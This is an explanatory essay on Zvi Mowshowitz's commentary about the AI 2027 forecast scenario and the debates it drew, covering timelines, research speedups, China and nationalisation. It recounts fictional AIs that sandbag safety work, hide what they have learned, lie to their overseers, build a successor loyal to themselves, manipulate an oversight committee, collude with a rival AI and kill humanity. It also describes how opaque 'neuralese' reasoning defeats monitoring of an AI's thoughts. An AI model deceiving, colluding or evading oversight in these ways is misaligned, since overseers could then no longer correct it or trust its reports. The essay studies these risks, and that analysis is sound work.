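# Zvi Mowshowitz on the AI 2027 scenario and the reactions to it

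## What AI 2027 predicted, and Zvi's part in it

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025, is a forecast told as a story. It follows AI from the unreliable assistants of 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027, first season by season and then month by month. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Near the end, the story splits into two branches. In one, humanity loses control of its AIs and dies, and in the other, a small group of people keeps control.

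Zvi Mowshowitz writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, largely about AI. He wrote two long posts about the scenario in the month it appeared and returned to it in June 2025. He was also involved in the project before it was public, which is relevant when judging his praise.

### The authors and the 2021 post

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work on OpenAI's governance team. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote detailed internal reports there on how the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely, human-level AI) might unfold. He quit in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, and he refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement when he left.

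Much of the scenario's early credibility came from "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. He had meant to carry its predictions all the way to AGI but, as he later put it, "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. By the authors' own account, the post got many things wrong. But more than a year before ChatGPT, it also predicted models that reason in writing before they answer, the use of more computation when answering, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. Zvi judged that the post has plenty of mistakes but is still about as good as such predictions ever look in hindsight. The successful predictions are specific, though they come from one post by one of the five authors, and the authors chose which ones to highlight.

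Three others wrote the content with him. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting contest. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy and had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, specialises in AI chips. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote their material as a story. He said in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he had been volunteering part-time since October 2024.

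### The story up to the choice

AI 2027 centres on a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 it sells agents, AIs that carry out tasks on a computer, but they bungle too many tasks to be widely used. Specialised coding agents do better, sometimes saving their users days. OpenBrain builds data centres big enough to train a model with 10^28 arithmetic operations, compared with 2×10^25 for GPT-4, and focuses on AIs that are good at AI research.

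The bet starts to succeed in early 2026. A model named Agent-1 raises OpenBrain's research progress multiplier to 1.5, so a week of work with AI help yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI help does not speed up. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take to run, so it is lower than the speedup in writing code. By late 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and the stock market has risen 30% in a year. China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, has begun to pool its researchers and chips behind one company, DeepCent.

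In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. In February Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough chips run a trained model. The theft takes under two hours, with about 25 servers each leaking roughly 4% of the file. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and from then on both governments treat AI as an arms race.

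In March, Agent-3 becomes the first superhuman coder. AI 2027 defines this as an AI that lets a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but AI progress becomes only four times faster, because experiments still need chips and extra coders help less and less. As research is automated too, progress becomes 10 times faster in June and about 50 times faster in September, when OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. This is the intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI ability that comes from AIs doing AI research.

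A technical change in March affects everything that follows in the scenario. Until then, the models reason in a chain of thought, using words that people can read. A model that chooses each word from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on only log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, per word, while the vectors inside it hold thousands of numbers. Agent-3 feeds those vectors straight back into itself, which could carry over a thousand times more information per step. AI 2027 calls this neuralese. It makes the model more capable, but people can no longer check what the model is thinking by reading its reasoning.

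Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. AI 2027 attributes this to training, which mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and, outside a few checkable areas, had no way to distinguish honest answers from answers that merely looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 wants to push AI research forward and regards the rules as an annoyance. It plans to build its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

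In September 2027 (Zvi's first post puts it in the middle of the year), evidence against Agent-4 begins to appear. When researchers add random noise to its workings, it gets better at some safety research, as though it had been deliberately doing that work badly. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover. Each sign can be explained innocently, and the probes are known for false alarms. In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times, and the White House sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

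### The race ending

The AI Futures Project wrote this ending first, and its members found it the most plausible. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain retrains the model a little and amends its written rules, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem.

Agent-4 now works out how its own mind functions and uses the knowledge to design Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November. Agent-5 is superb at office politics and makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China, frightened, offers large concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. By December Agent-5 is superintelligent and advises most senior officials. AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

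In 2028 Agent-5 becomes publicly available, takes over much of the economy, and persuades the military to let it design and run new weapons. Special economic zones are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs broker a peace under which both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The treaty is a sham, because the two AIs are both misaligned and have made a bargain with each other. Life is very good for a while, but in mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons to take the land, and drones hunt down the survivors.

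Up to that last step, the scenario resembles what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose control by steadily handing decisions over to AIs. This ending differs because it involves a plot by the AIs and a sudden takeover, neither of which gradual disempowerment requires.

### The slowdown ending

Here the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message each other in English. It brings in outside experts, who isolate several saved versions of the model and question each about the same research. The versions tell lies that contradict one another. Agent-4 turns out to have largely worked out how to read the insides of AI models and to have hidden this for its own use. OpenBrain shuts it down and restarts older models.

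As a technical remedy, the researchers give up neuralese and make the new model, Safer-1, think in English. They avoid rewarding it for thoughts that look nice, since that would teach it to hide its plans behind innocent wording. The change slows research, with Safer-1 multiplying progress by 20 where Agent-4 had reached 70. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is much the same, but people can see the misalignment by reading its thoughts. That lets researchers try different training methods and compare what they intended with what they got. By January 2028 this has produced Safer-2, which is aligned and whose thoughts people can still read.

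Safer-3, however, returns to a more advanced design whose reasoning humans cannot follow, on the theory that Safer-2 can follow it for them. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, by April. At that point the safety team relies on tests written mostly by AIs.

OpenBrain can make up for the lost months because the President uses emergency powers to give the project its American rivals' chips, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. China's AI, which was never fixed, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal and betrays its own government in return for a share of the resources of space. Prosperity follows, then a bloodless coup in China around 2030, then the settlement of the solar system. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee that controls the AIs ever gives up its power.

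The AI Futures Project does not recommend this path. It concedes that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and describes it as muddling through with luck. Zvi agreed in his first post that a single pause and rollback works in this ending only under some rather fortunate assumptions.

### What kind of forecast it was

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the drafts. Through 2026 the story mostly extends existing trends. From 2027 AI speeds up AI research, and the authors thought events could plausibly move up to five times slower or faster than they wrote. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had wanted the story to be as plausible as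 possible at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes the whole less likely.

Much of the later argument was about the scenario's dates, which are based partly on the growth of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation group METR had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. AI 2027 assumes superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, so that by March 2027 AI can complete tasks of several years with 80% reliability.

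*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement on the scenario's site, gave forecasts for the superhuman coder that were mostly later than that. Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting group FutureSearch co-wrote the supplement but not the story.

| Forecaster | Median year | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
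| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

These figures are overall judgements. Lifland's two formal models gave 2027 and 2028, and he made his own figure later in case the models were wrong. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, by Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, gives the group's reasons for a still later date. The supplement has no figure for Kokotajlo, but his median for AGI was 2027 when the team settled the plot and 2028 by the time they published.

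The story keeps 2027 because the authors thought it the most likely single year, the mode. This can easily differ from the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman coder a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over the decades after. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that 2027 will end without a superhuman coder. The median usually falls later than the mode in forecasts of this sort, because an invention can arrive much later than expected but only a little sooner.

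The site did state the difference at the time. Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, copied the original text there, and it gives the scenario authors' medians as 2028 to 2030 and their modes as 2027 to 2028. The title "AI 2027" made this easy to miss. The project admitted in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that it had not reported the old medians very prominently. Zvi introduced the scenario as an attempt at a "baseline or median" one. That fits the pace of events within 2027, which the authors called roughly their median guess, but not the date. In the interview that Zvi's first post covers, Alexander put the chance of things going about that fast at only around 20%.

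### Zvi's ties to the project

Zvi disclosed his involvement with the project near the top of his first post. He had played the wargame version of the scenario, in which participants act as companies, governments and AIs. He had also read the website before publication and sent some minor notes. As a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund that uses recommenders to rank its applicants, he had ranked the project first among all the charities in the round, and he said he would do so again.

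Zvi valued the scenario's detail. He wrote that many people say they expect AGI in a few years, but that a date alone gives readers nothing to argue with, while a concrete sequence of events lets them find the step where they disagree. He urged his readers to read the scenario and make up their own minds, and summarised it in no more than a sentence or two.

Zvi covered the scenario in two posts. The first goes through Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, with Zvi's comments. The second, planned for the following day, collects other people's reactions. Neither sets out his own objections systematically. He said he lacked the time for that and might do it in a third post, which does not seem to have appeared. He returned to the scenario at length in June 2025, to assess someone else's critique of the timeline model, so readers have to find his own disagreements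 in his remarks on other people's arguments.

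## The podcast post of April 2025

Zvi's first post gives a timestamp and a paraphrase for each exchange in the Patel interview, and often a comment. The interview, published as the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, lasts almost three hours. Patel was sceptical and spent the first half arguing that AI could not speed up research, or the physical economy, nearly as much as AI 2027 predicts. Zvi sided with the authors on almost every point. When he disagreed with them about speed, he usually thought they had conceded too much to Patel.

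### How much faster AI research could go

Patel asked how much sooner the world would have reached the AI of 2025 if superhuman coders had existed in 2017. Kokotajlo guessed that algorithms would have advanced 5 times faster, because researchers could have tested small ideas almost immediately. He guessed that AI as a whole would have advanced only 2.5 times faster, because computing power would have grown at its usual pace. For example, if algorithms supplied three eighths of progress and compute supplied the rest, the overall speedup would be 3/8 × 5 + 5/8 × 1 = 2.5.

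Kokotajlo did not give that split and probably used a rule of thumb. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement on the scenario's site, halves the speedup in algorithms to get the overall speedup. An exactly even split between algorithms and compute would give 3, but the difference hardly matters for larger speedups.

Kokotajlo guessed that an AI able to do the whole job of the best human researcher would make algorithmic progress 25 times faster. The supplement shows how uncertain these numbers are. For superhuman coders, it assumes code is about 100 times quicker to write and estimates how much that helps when experiments still take time to run. Giving all the chips to one project at a time might yield a factor of 1.5 to 3, running smaller experiments 1.2 to 2, wasting fewer experiments 1.2 to 2, and so on. The product is 5.8, which the supplement lowers to 5.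 The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. The supplement rejects that as too high and uses surveys instead, which gave 24 and 26. Some of these were informal polls with as few as six respondents.

The table has their median guesses for each step, assuming that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that nobody adds chips for training.

| AI reached | Algorithmic progress multiplier | Time to the next step, humans alone | Time to the next step, with AI help |
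|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (or none, at 15%) | about 4 months |
| Superhuman researcher | 25 | 19 years | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher | 250 | 95 years | about 2 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

Patel's main objection was that AI companies are not short of researchers. He had heard that only 20 or 30 people at a lab make the core discoveries in training. If more researchers were so valuable, he said, Google would have moved its best people from everywhere else onto the problem. He made a comparison with Napoleon, who was said to be worth 40,000 soldiers, and argued that ten Napoleons would not have been worth 400,000.

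Kokotajlo accepted nearly all of this. He said that the model already includes massive diminishing returns to more minds working in parallel, and that faster thinking also stops helping at some point. By mid-2027 in the story, the only things that matter are the amount of compute for experiments and research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The 25 is his guess at the speedup after accounting for those limits.

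Zvi found this convincing and called broad scepticism "a rather bizarre position to take". He wrote that a company whose best people can direct armies of fast, clever agents will get things done much faster. That is surely right, but Patel was asking how much faster, and Zvi's reply doesn't help with that. The supplement is more useful, estimating that making every researcher 30 times faster, with the same chips, would speed up progress only about 7 times. Getting from 7 to 25 requires adding gains from more copies and better taste, then subtracting something because the copies share the same blind spots.

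The compute objection therefore depends on how far taste can make up for a shortage of chips. In 2026 Lifland told AXRP that in the project's newer model, unlimited coding labour would speed up software research by only about 15 times. A very fast intelligence explosion would have to come mostly from taste, because researchers with five times better taste get five times more from each experiment. He added that nobody has publicly studied how quickly taste improves as AIs become more generally capable. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calculates that a 2,500-fold speedup would require choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times more from each, eliminating the bugs that waste half of them, and using 25 times less compute per experiment. The essay calls any one of these a remarkable achievement.

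Patel asked why models that have read nearly everything have made no discoveries by connecting what they know. Kokotajlo answered that nobody had trained them to, and that in the scenario coding has to be automated first. Zvi bet that a determined effort could solve this problem of taste sooner than in AI 2027, though he was not sure that anyone should make the effort before AI could speed up the work. The only evidence he gave was that people had barely tried.

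A reader commenting on thezvi, the Substack edition of the newsletter, raised a different difficulty, that once the easy research problems are gone, the rest might get harder as quickly as the AIs get better. Neither Patel nor Zvi pressed this. The takeoff supplement does allow for it, which is why the human-only times in the table rise from 4 years to 95. But the multipliers rise nearly as fast, and both columns are largely guesswork. Lifland later acknowledged that the separate timeline model left out this kind of diminishing return.

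### Organisations, factories and culture

Patel also doubted that hundreds of thousands of AIs could work well together from the start. He said nobody on the savannah could have simply thought up the joint-stock company, and guessed that the AIs would need about five years to learn to run such a large organisation. AI 2027 allows six to eight months. Kokotajlo pointed out that five years at 50 times human speed is 250 years of experience for the AIs. Alexander said that working together would be like starting a business with a hundred identical twins who would never betray you.

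Zvi thought they could have gone further. Human bureaucracies are slow and wasteful mainly because their members want different things and cannot trust each other, and Patel had already granted that the AIs would share goals. At worst, the AIs could copy human institutions. The reply is strong, but another reader on thezvi found a gap in it. Once AIs learn on the job, each copy knows different things, and overwriting one with another erases what it learned. The copies would still have to write reports and summaries for each other, and could still make honest mistakes, like the mix-up between metric and imperial units that led NASA to lose a Mars probe. Coordination would be much easier for them than for people, but it would still take some effort.

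Patel argued that invention mostly comes from people trying things, often before anyone has a theory, as when the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He said it also depends on progress elsewhere in the economy. He imagined asking a million superintelligences in the 1960s to cure cancer. If the cure needed a computer simulation of a cell, they would first have to build up decades of chip manufacturing. Zvi wrote that he was confused about why this was relevant, but Patel's point is clear enough in the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript. Even superintelligences working in one field may have to wait for hardware from another. Alexander answered that there is probably more than one way to cure cancer, and that the AIs would look for the one with the fewest such obstacles.

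Kokotajlo agreed that the superintelligences would need a lot of real-world experience. In the story they get it within about a year, because the government deploys them everywhere and factories build and test what they design. Alexander compared this to the American car plants that switched to making bombers in the Second World War, which took about three years to reach a bomber an hour. He thought superintelligence could do a similar conversion three times faster. When Kokotajlo asked when a robot economy could run without humans, Patel guessed perhaps 2040. Kokotajlo took that as ten years instead of one and concluded that they agreed on the basic model.

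Zvi replied that a superintelligence would be better at tinkering too, and that it was "so bizarre" not to expect rapid progress in robotics, even if it went slower than in the story. This only partly answers Patel, because better judgement reduces the number of experiments needed but doesn't make a cell divide faster or concrete set sooner. Several of Zvi's readers made this point about infrastructure. One noted that a chip takes months to go through a factory however clever the people running it are, and another, who works in infrastructure, thought 2040 far more plausible. Some of these delays would also affect the run-up to superintelligence, since the data centres need power. But Patel's objection about experiments applies mostly to 2028 and after, when the AIs are already superintelligent. If he is right, the takeover comes years later, and people have longer to notice that something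 is wrong.

Regulation could also slow things down. Alexander conceded that without an arms race the AIs might sit in their data centres waiting for permission to act. Zvi thought the money alone would be enough to overcome regulation, since any country that held back would expect another to go ahead. A reader answered with the Cold War, when governments built tens of thousands of warheads despite mass protest, while opposition and lawsuits largely stopped civilian nuclear power. The example favours Alexander's version, because military rivalry overcame resistance that commercial value did not.

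Patel's last argument about speed came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that humans owe their success mainly to accumulated culture. For example, clever European explorers starved where the locals ate well. Alexander replied that the locals had a head start of 50,000 years, and that a team of modern botanists could work out which Australian plants are edible in far less time. Zvi felt that even this conceded too much, and called the argument "intelligence denialism". He thinks humans relied on culture because they were not smart enough, and did not live long enough, to do without it. That may be true, but he doesn't argue for it. Alexander's reply is stronger because it holds even if Henrich is right about humans.

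### The endings and alignment

Zvi and the authors agreed that the slowdown ending relies on luck. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took more than two or three months, but could not find one with geopolitics that seemed realistic. In the ending they published, he said, "we barely got by". *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". They all already thought alignment was hard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

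The race ending depends on people seeing signs of misalignment and carrying on. Patel thought conspiring AIs would get caught, since liars find it hard to keep a false story consistent. Kokotajlo pointed out that in the scenario they do get caught, and the company goes ahead anyway because the evidence is inconclusive and China is close behind. Alexander added that people used to say they would worry once an AI lied to them, but now AIs lie all the time and everyone dismisses it because they understand how training produces it.

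Zvi expected the same. He has a series of posts called "[N] Boats and a Helicopter", after the joke about the man in a flood who turns away every rescuer because he is waiting for God to save him. He wrote that developers repeatedly shrug or apply a shallow patch when something happens that would have alarmed people had they heard about it in advance. He didn't think the signs so far were reason to stop using current models, but he worried that the habit would persist "when it counts". The pattern he describes is real, but ignoring a fault in a weak model does little harm, and a company might behave differently if the stakes were obvious. In the scenario, the race with China stops it from doing so.

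Patel also said that some of the problems people used to worry about had gone away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, used to ask how anyone could tell an AI what they wanted without being disastrously misunderstood, but GPT-4 understands ordinary requests. Alexander and Kokotajlo agreed that this was good news. Around 2015, Kokotajlo had expected AGI to come from systems trained to win video games, which would have learned to pursue goals long before they understood people. But both noted that companies were now training language models to act as agents, which brings back some of the old danger.

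Zvi granted that there had been positive surprises but was "rather tired of this being treated as some huge gotcha". He argued that today's models do roughly what users have in mind, which is good enough because the models are not yet powerful enough for the difference to matter. As they get better at changing the world, the gap between what people ask for and what they want becomes more dangerous. Users will also want agents that get the task done, which gives developers a reason to weaken the models' common sense, and common sense is a poor guide once the world becomes strange. In his view, telling an AI to follow the spirit of a request does not solve the problem, because a very capable system could also carry out that instruction in a way nobody intended. He thought Yudkowsky held the same position, and invited correction.

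Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI that understands what people want will also act on it. Alexander gave an example of one that doesn't. If human raters reward answers that cite sources but never check that the sources exist, the AI learns to invent them, and more intelligence won't fix this because the training rewarded inventing sources. Agents get rewards for success, he said, and only a small share of their training tells them not to cheat. They might end up like a startup founder who obeys regulations to stay out of jail. Zvi called this version of the failure "a great choice for the scenario". It shows that understanding is not enough, but not that the resulting errors must be fatal. For that, Zvi relied on the claim that human values are fragile, so that even a slightly wrong goal ends badly when a powerful system pursues it. He did not defend the claim in this post.

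Kokotajlo put the chance of doom at about 70%, because so many separate things have to go right to avoid it. Alexander's figure, the lowest on the team, was about 20%, and it excludes futures in which people survive under an oligarchy. He had not ruled out "alignment by default", in which ordinary training produces AIs with acceptable goals. He also thought that AIs might solve alignment for people before escaping their control, since even a misaligned AI would have reason to learn how to align its successors.

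Zvi agreed about the successors. He wrote that he was "reasonably close" to 100% convinced that alignment by default would fail, and that Alexander was "basically on the hopium". That is a very confident view on a question the AI 2027 team had no real model of. Lifland said on AXRP that the AIs in the story are misaligned mostly because that was the team's median view going in, and that he was confused about how likely alignment was to go well. The scenario illustrates how misalignment might happen, but it isn't a separate reason to expect it.

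### China, nationalisation and transparency

Kokotajlo thought it would be terrible if China built superintelligence first, and he did not tell Patel that America should stop racing. But he also thought that an all-out race would end with humans losing control of their AIs. In his view, the United States would have to slow down enough to work on alignment without giving up its lead, and its leaders would then have to agree to share power. Zvi doubted that any such path existed. He added that even a country that struck the right balance would have to solve the technical problems.

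By July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors were calling for a verified slowdown by both the United States and China, with development spread over "maybe a decade or so", in Larsen's words. Lawfare describes the two countries in the plan as being extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither feels it has to race. Slowing down together would remove the problem of China catching up, provided that each side could verify what the other was doing.

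Patel was the most opposed to nationalisation. He thought it would move decisions from the people who care about safety to officials who care about beating China, and provoke China into racing harder. Zvi wrote that Kokotajlo had changed his mind several times. In the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, Kokotajlo describes a simpler change. He had been against nationalisation three years earlier, lost faith in the companies, and was now "still for, but I'm uncertain". Alexander thought the merits of nationalisation depended on who was in charge, and that company leaders had so far said slightly better things about alignment than politicians had.

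Zvi agreed that the lab heads were better than the politicians, but not that they were clearly better than career national security officials. Based partly on private conversations, he expected those officials to take safety very seriously when the time came, because they are used to dangerous technologies. He did not expect the same of the current executive leadership, and he wouldn't have wanted nationalisation at that point. Much of his optimism about the officials seems to depend on the private conversations, which readers can't check.

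Kokotajlo had once favoured secrecy, so that a responsible company could build up a lead and use it to work on safety, but he no longer believed that the leading company would do so. He wanted companies to tell the public what their AIs can do and to publish the rules they train those AIs to follow, so that several hundred alignment researchers could work on the problem instead of about ten inside one company. Patel warned that clumsy rules could do harm. If the government punished a lab whenever its AI talked about taking over, the lab would train the AI to stop talking about it. Kokotajlo shared the worry, saying that government lacks the expertise and companies lack the incentives. Zvi gave the same reason for supporting transparency, liability and more expertise in government, and for opposing rules about how labs should do the technical work.

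### Too little coordination, and too much

Patel asked why people couldn't handle unreliable AIs the way they handle unreliable humans, by spreading power so widely that no group can take over. He noted that groups theorists expect to unite, such as the working class, mostly don't. Kokotajlo answered with the example of the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Cortés had to turn back and fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, but the Spaniards still conquered Mexico. Zvi expected highly similar AIs to coordinate closely, but he agreed with Kokotajlo that humans could lose even if the AIs didn't coordinate, because the AIs would be fighting over a future that humans no longer controlled.

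Probably the most distinctive argument in the post is that people can have either too much or too little ability to coordinate and steer events together. If they have too much, whoever holds the controls can impose their will on everyone else. Kokotajlo had this danger in mind when he told Luisa Rodriguez in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from October 2025, that about ten AI minds might end up deciding almost everything. If people have too little, competition determines what happens, and humans lose. People who assume that alignment is solved tend to worry only about concentrated power, which Zvi called a crucial mistake. Aligned AIs do what their owners ask, but owners who let the AI decide will outcompete those who insist on deciding for themselves. Gradual disempowerment can therefore happen even if alignment works and no AI disobeys.

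His example was the wargame. Alexander had wondered whether people would listen to a superintelligence that could tell them which policies were good, and hoped that an adviser everyone trusted might settle many political disputes. Zvi reported that the players in his group all came to follow the AIs' advice. He took this as a sign that loss of control is inevitable "if you don't do something big to stop it", because anyone who refused to listen would lose to those who listened.

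One game among people who already took the scenario seriously can't show what governments would do. Following good advice is also different from losing the power to refuse it. Zvi's point about competition is stronger, because it explains why refusing might put people too far behind their rivals. But it holds only as long as rivals can't agree on limits, and later in the same post he wrote that he expected the necessary coordination to be easier once everyone had superintelligence. If so, the AIs that people are tempted to hand control to could also help them keep it, and Zvi doesn't say in the post which effect would be larger.

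Zvi applied the same reasoning to digital minds. Patel feared that future societies might make such minds suffer on the scale of factory farming, and Kokotajlo hoped that sharing power more widely would bring in people who cared. Zvi replied that the larger group would still need to coordinate very well to enforce a ban. He thought that if the experiences of digital minds matter, humanity might have to choose between losing control of the future to them, treating them horribly, and not creating them. He strongly preferred not to create them, but did not know how people could make that choice last.

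## The responses post of April 2025

Zvi's second post came out the next day and gathered other people's reactions, starting with Kevin Roose's coverage in the New York Times. The AI Futures Project counted nearly a million visitors to the scenario's website within a few weeks, and also published its own replies to critics.

### What a concrete story is good for

Some of the praise came from people who expected events to go differently. Max Harms, writing for MIRI, called the scenario "really impressive" and had been telling lots of people to read it. He thought it was right to emphasise AIs improving AI. But he expected several companies to race closely instead of one leading, and to sell models like Agent-3 instead of keeping them in-house. He also warned that people would later judge the scenario too fast.

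Such a story can be worth writing even if it turns out wrong, because critics can point to the exact step they doubt, which they can't do with a bare prediction like "AGI by 2028". The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, for example, thought AIs would take longer to become good coders than to ace the coding benchmarks. Lifland commented that the team had hoped for this sort of disagreement, and that the timeline forecast does estimate the gap between benchmarks and real work. The host answered that the estimate left out some of his concerns. He expected AIs to beat humans on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but thought they would still lack knowledge that only specialist firms and top researchers have. He also objected to the forecast's 80% success rate, which he called "shockingly unreliable" for anything fully autonomous. An AI that succeeds at 80% of its tasks gets through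 five in a row only about a third of the time.

A writer called Yitzi wrote a rival scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30% chance, a story about the most likely course of events would leave out each one, but the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This is one reason the project's median dates were later than those in AI 2027.

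### Can a forecast help to cause what it predicts?

Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, argued that trying to predict AI accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", in a post that she later discussed on Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. The authors advertise their forecasting credentials and present their research as a very specific narrative, which in her view gives readers, especially those who haven't thought much about AI, the illusion that the near future is more or less settled. The danger is that officials who believe a race with China is coming will prepare for one, and China will respond to the preparations.

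AI 2027 states in a footnote that its authors are emphatically not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events they depict don't happen. That addresses their intentions, but Huang's charge was mostly about effects. The two endings are a better answer because they show that a human decision changes the outcome. But the story doesn't fork until October 2027, and then a committee of ten makes the choice. One of Zvi's readers wanted to challenge the assumption that so few people would decide, and proposed a version in which a recession makes investors demand revenue, the lab has to use its chips to serve Agent-2 to customers, and the wider public reaction leads to regulation.

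Another reader asked whether anything like the scenario had reached elite policy circles. In May 2025 JD Vance, the American vice president, told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the scenario. In *AI #117*, Zvi called this a surprise, "in a good way!" Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

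That exchange gives some support to both Huang and the authors. The scenario had reached someone with real power over the outcome, and he was thinking about the right question. He was also thinking about it as a race, although he may well have done so before reading the scenario. Huang's worry is most serious if the race depends on what leaders believe about each other, because a public warning can do little to worsen a race that would happen anyway. The authors' later call for a verified slowdown at least gives readers something to work towards, which the original story mostly didn't.

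### China and open models

Many people thought the story makes China too passive. Beijing pools its chips and researchers and steals Agent-2, then mostly tries to catch up or asks for a pause. Harms doubted that China would clearly fall behind, and if it didn't, it would not need to "wake up". The AI Explained host thought AI 2027 underestimated the chance of China matching or overtaking the United States. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the doubt was widespread and promised a separate post making its case.

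Later evidence partly supports the critics. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models in 2026 at roughly two to three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14. The gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its export controls. Anthropic, which sells competing models and supports the controls, attributes the small gap to talented researchers, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's.

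If distillation is much of the reason the gap is narrow, the gap could widen again once the leading company stopped selling its best models, as OpenBrain does. Such comparisons also tend to miss models that companies keep private. So the narrow gap in 2026 is only weak evidence about a race between secret models in late 2027. But if the gap did stay that small, the committee's choice would be even harder than in the story, because any delay could end America's lead.

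Open models, whose weights anyone can download, have almost no role in AI 2027. Alexander defended this in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, arguing that they would matter little in such a world. When AI help makes algorithmic progress 50 times faster, as in the scenario, a model three months behind lacks 150 months (twelve and a half years) of progress at the ordinary pace. If progress were only 3 times faster, the same model would be nine months behind and might still compete. Someone who doubts the intelligence explosion therefore has no reason to accept the conclusion about open models.

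A model that has fallen far behind can also do harm. If open models trailed by a year, in early 2029 anyone could download an AI as capable as the best of early 2028 and remove its safeguards. The story barely covers how governments would respond. Open models also already matter commercially. Asia Society notes that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese, and that the demand came partly from people who wanted cheap open models to run agents. The ranking covers only traffic through that service.

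### Weapons, power and money

Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubted that sheer intelligence could produce major military breakthroughs, though he didn't rule it out. He argued that someone with an idea for a new missile or drone has to build prototypes, test them and set up factories, and Zvi's post quotes him as saying that "an AI in a datacenter can't do that stuff."

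A reader answered that software takes up much of the time needed to develop a weapon, and that a superhuman design engineer would catch many faults before anyone built a prototype. Alexander expected hacking, which needs no factory, to be among the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics. But Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that being the best at cyberwar would not be nearly enough to leave an enemy defenceless. In a ground attack, it argues, an AI might find the way through prepared defences that keeps losses lowest, but they would still be high.

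Lee's objection is strongest against the idea that a lead of a few months in 2027 would be militarily decisive. It is weaker from 2028, when governments in the story have given the AIs factories. From then on the question is how fast the AIs can build and test, which Zvi had already discussed in his first post. The takeover in the race ending also doesn't require the AIs to defeat a prepared army, because the army has already let them design and run its weapons.

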